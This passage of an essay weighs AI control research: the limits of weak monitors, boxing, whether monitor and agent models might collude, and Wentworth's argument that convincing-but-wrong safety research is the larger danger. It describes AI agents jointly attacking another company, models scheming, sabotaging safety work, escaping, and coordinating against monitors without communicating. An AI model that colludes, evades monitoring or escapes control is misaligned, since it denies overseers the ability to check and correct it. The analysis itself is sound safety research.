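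A weaker monitor can make up for some of this. It can spend longer on each action than the agent did, look up information and ask people about difficult cases. Checking work is also often easier than doing it. A student may be able to follow each step of a mathematical proof they could never have found. But software doesn't come with a proof that it is harmless, and a reviewer may not know which property to check.

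Developers could also find other reasons to trust a model. They might study one model closely while keeping it under control, become convinced that it was not scheming, and then use it to monitor the next. *T* would then rise along with *F*. But each step would rely on the one before. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being sound, ten steps would all be sound only about 60% of the time. A monitor that developers wrongly trusted could also help its successor gain their trust.

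Some computer scientists have used the theory of computation to argue that total containment is impossible in principle. A superintelligence could run any program, and no procedure can determine for every possible program whether running it would harm people.

This result limits guarantees much more than it limits monitoring. A monitor does not have to be able to analyze every possible program, because it can refuse to run the ones it can't analyze.

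However, refusing actions the monitor doesn't understand sacrifices more useful work as the gap widens. Suppose a monitor understands 99% of what the current agents propose, and the company blocks the rest. If the monitor understands only half of what their successors propose, the company has to choose between blocking half of the work and allowing actions that nothing has properly checked. The blocked half probably includes much of what made the new model worth building. This is a milder form of Chalmers's conclusion about the leakproof world. A company can stay safe by allowing only what a weak monitor understands, but it then gains less and less from a stronger AI.

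*Catching Treacherous Turn* gives boxing a significant chance of success if the AI's intelligence is limited and people use it only a limited number of times. AI companies do not meet the second condition. Across OpenAI's tens of millions of internal coding sessions, even one failure per million would mean dozens of failures.

Yampolskiy still believes that confinement can only delay the problem. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes that his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. In a 2026 interview, The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, he describes boxing in the same way and says he would rather build narrow tools for particular problems than general superintelligence.

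The scaling objection is therefore right that trusted monitoring with a fixed monitor has a limit, and Greenblatt accepts something close to this. But we can't tell from it when that limit will be reached. A company could look for the limit by testing the monitor on harmful acts that are increasingly hard to detect and recording how many it missed, although the test could include only acts its designers were able to invent.

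### Would the models cover for one another?

Using a stronger monitor, as OpenAI does, is the obvious response to a widening gap, but it brings back the risk that the monitor will collude with the agent.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, argued in a 2019 report that developers could readily avoid collusion, even among superintelligent systems. He reasoned that cooperating against people is harder for systems that are independent and differ in their abilities, knowledge and roles. If one system's job is to propose a plan and another's is to find fault with it, the second succeeds by exposing problems in the first one's plan.

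An honest system in the group would also be dangerous to the others. To conspire safely, each member has to tell which systems will join it and which will report it. It may have no reliable way to do this when there are many systems of different origins. People who want to bribe an official have the same problem when they can't tell which officials are honest.

Drexler's argument is good, but it depends on how different the systems are. Bostrom's oracles would have only slightly different code, so they would probably share most of their faults, and he suggested them only as a slight improvement. Companies today train their models with similar methods on much of the same text, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Shlegeris's view that AI models' loyalties are strongly correlated is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers can readily get independent models.

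In OpenAI's July incident, agents running on two different models joined the same attack. This is only partial evidence against Drexler, because the agents were all trying to pass the same test and none was assigned to catch the others. Drexler would have predicted cooperation in that case, so the incident does not show that a monitor with a different job would have joined in.

Cutting off communication between the agent and the monitor would help, but it may not be enough to stop them from working together. Confinement in Lampson's sense limits the information that can pass between programs, but agents that can predict each other may still be able to coordinate without communicating. Copies of one model are probably good at predicting each other.

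A company could follow Drexler's advice and make collusion more difficult by buying its monitor from a competitor, or by having an outside organisation train one on different data. Either choice would mean showing confidential work to outsiders or paying to train a second model nearly as good as the first. Collusion is a strong objection to using a model to monitor its own copies, but a much weaker one to using a well-chosen mixture of weak, old and independently trained monitors.

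### Is control aimed at the wrong risk?

In January 2025, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a case against control research that would apply even if monitors were perfect. Control researchers mostly worry about early AIs of roughly human ability that deliberately work against their developers. Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence, and that deliberate deception by the earlier AIs is not the most likely way for people to reach superintelligence unprepared.

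He expects companies to ask those earlier AIs how to make a superintelligence safe. The answers may be what he calls "slop", work that looks good to reviewers but is wrong in ways they cannot see. An AI that isn't hiding anything could still produce slop if developers trained it to write research that reviewers approve of, because it may have learned only to be convincing. The company then believes it has solved the problem, builds the superintelligence and loses control of it.

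A monitor that looks for scheming would flag nothing in this story, because the mistakes are honest and nobody is scheming. Greenblatt's example of a model sabotaging safety research leads to the same bad result, but there the bad work is deliberate, and a monitor might find some trace of that in the model's reasoning.

Defenders of control answer that it is meant for early AIs that people cannot yet trust, not for a superintelligence. It would let people get useful work from these early AIs, and they could use the time gained to solve the harder problem of making a superintelligence safe. Control could also produce evidence. A company that caught a model trying to escape could study its plan, find out how close it came to succeeding, and warn other developers whose models might be in a similar state.

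An invented example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe from AI is 20%, with 3 percentage points from early scheming models and 17 from later superintelligence. If control removed all of the early risk and did nothing else, 17% would remain, which supports Wentworth's view that researchers should work on something else. If the controlled models also did research that cut the later risk by a quarter, the total would fall to just under 13%, and the research would have reduced risk more than removing the early threat did. But if their research was convincing but wrong, it could raise the later risk by making companies overconfident.

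Much of the disagreement therefore concerns whether people can tell good safety research from bad. If they usually can, controlled AIs could be very useful, and Wentworth's objection is much weaker. Otherwise, control gives a company more research, but the research is no more reliable. Control researchers can partly test this by giving reviewers a mixture of sound and subtly flawed work on questions with known answers. The results would be less informative about superintelligence, because nobody yet knows the answers there.

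The value of the evidence depends on whether people are willing to act on it. Catching an AI can change a company's behaviour, but OpenAI let the June run continue despite a clear warning and made the large changes only after its agents had harmed another company.

Using control to gain time has a similar weakness. Writing on AI boxes has mostly been about whether containment is feasible, which can leave the impression that a box that held would be enough. If one company slows down to keep its agents under control and its competitors don't, it gains time only until one of them builds a superintelligence. Wentworth's objection shows that a company with excellent monitors could still make the mistake he fears and get no warning from them. It doesn't show that control is useless, since an early model that escaped could do great harm long before anyone builds a superintelligence.
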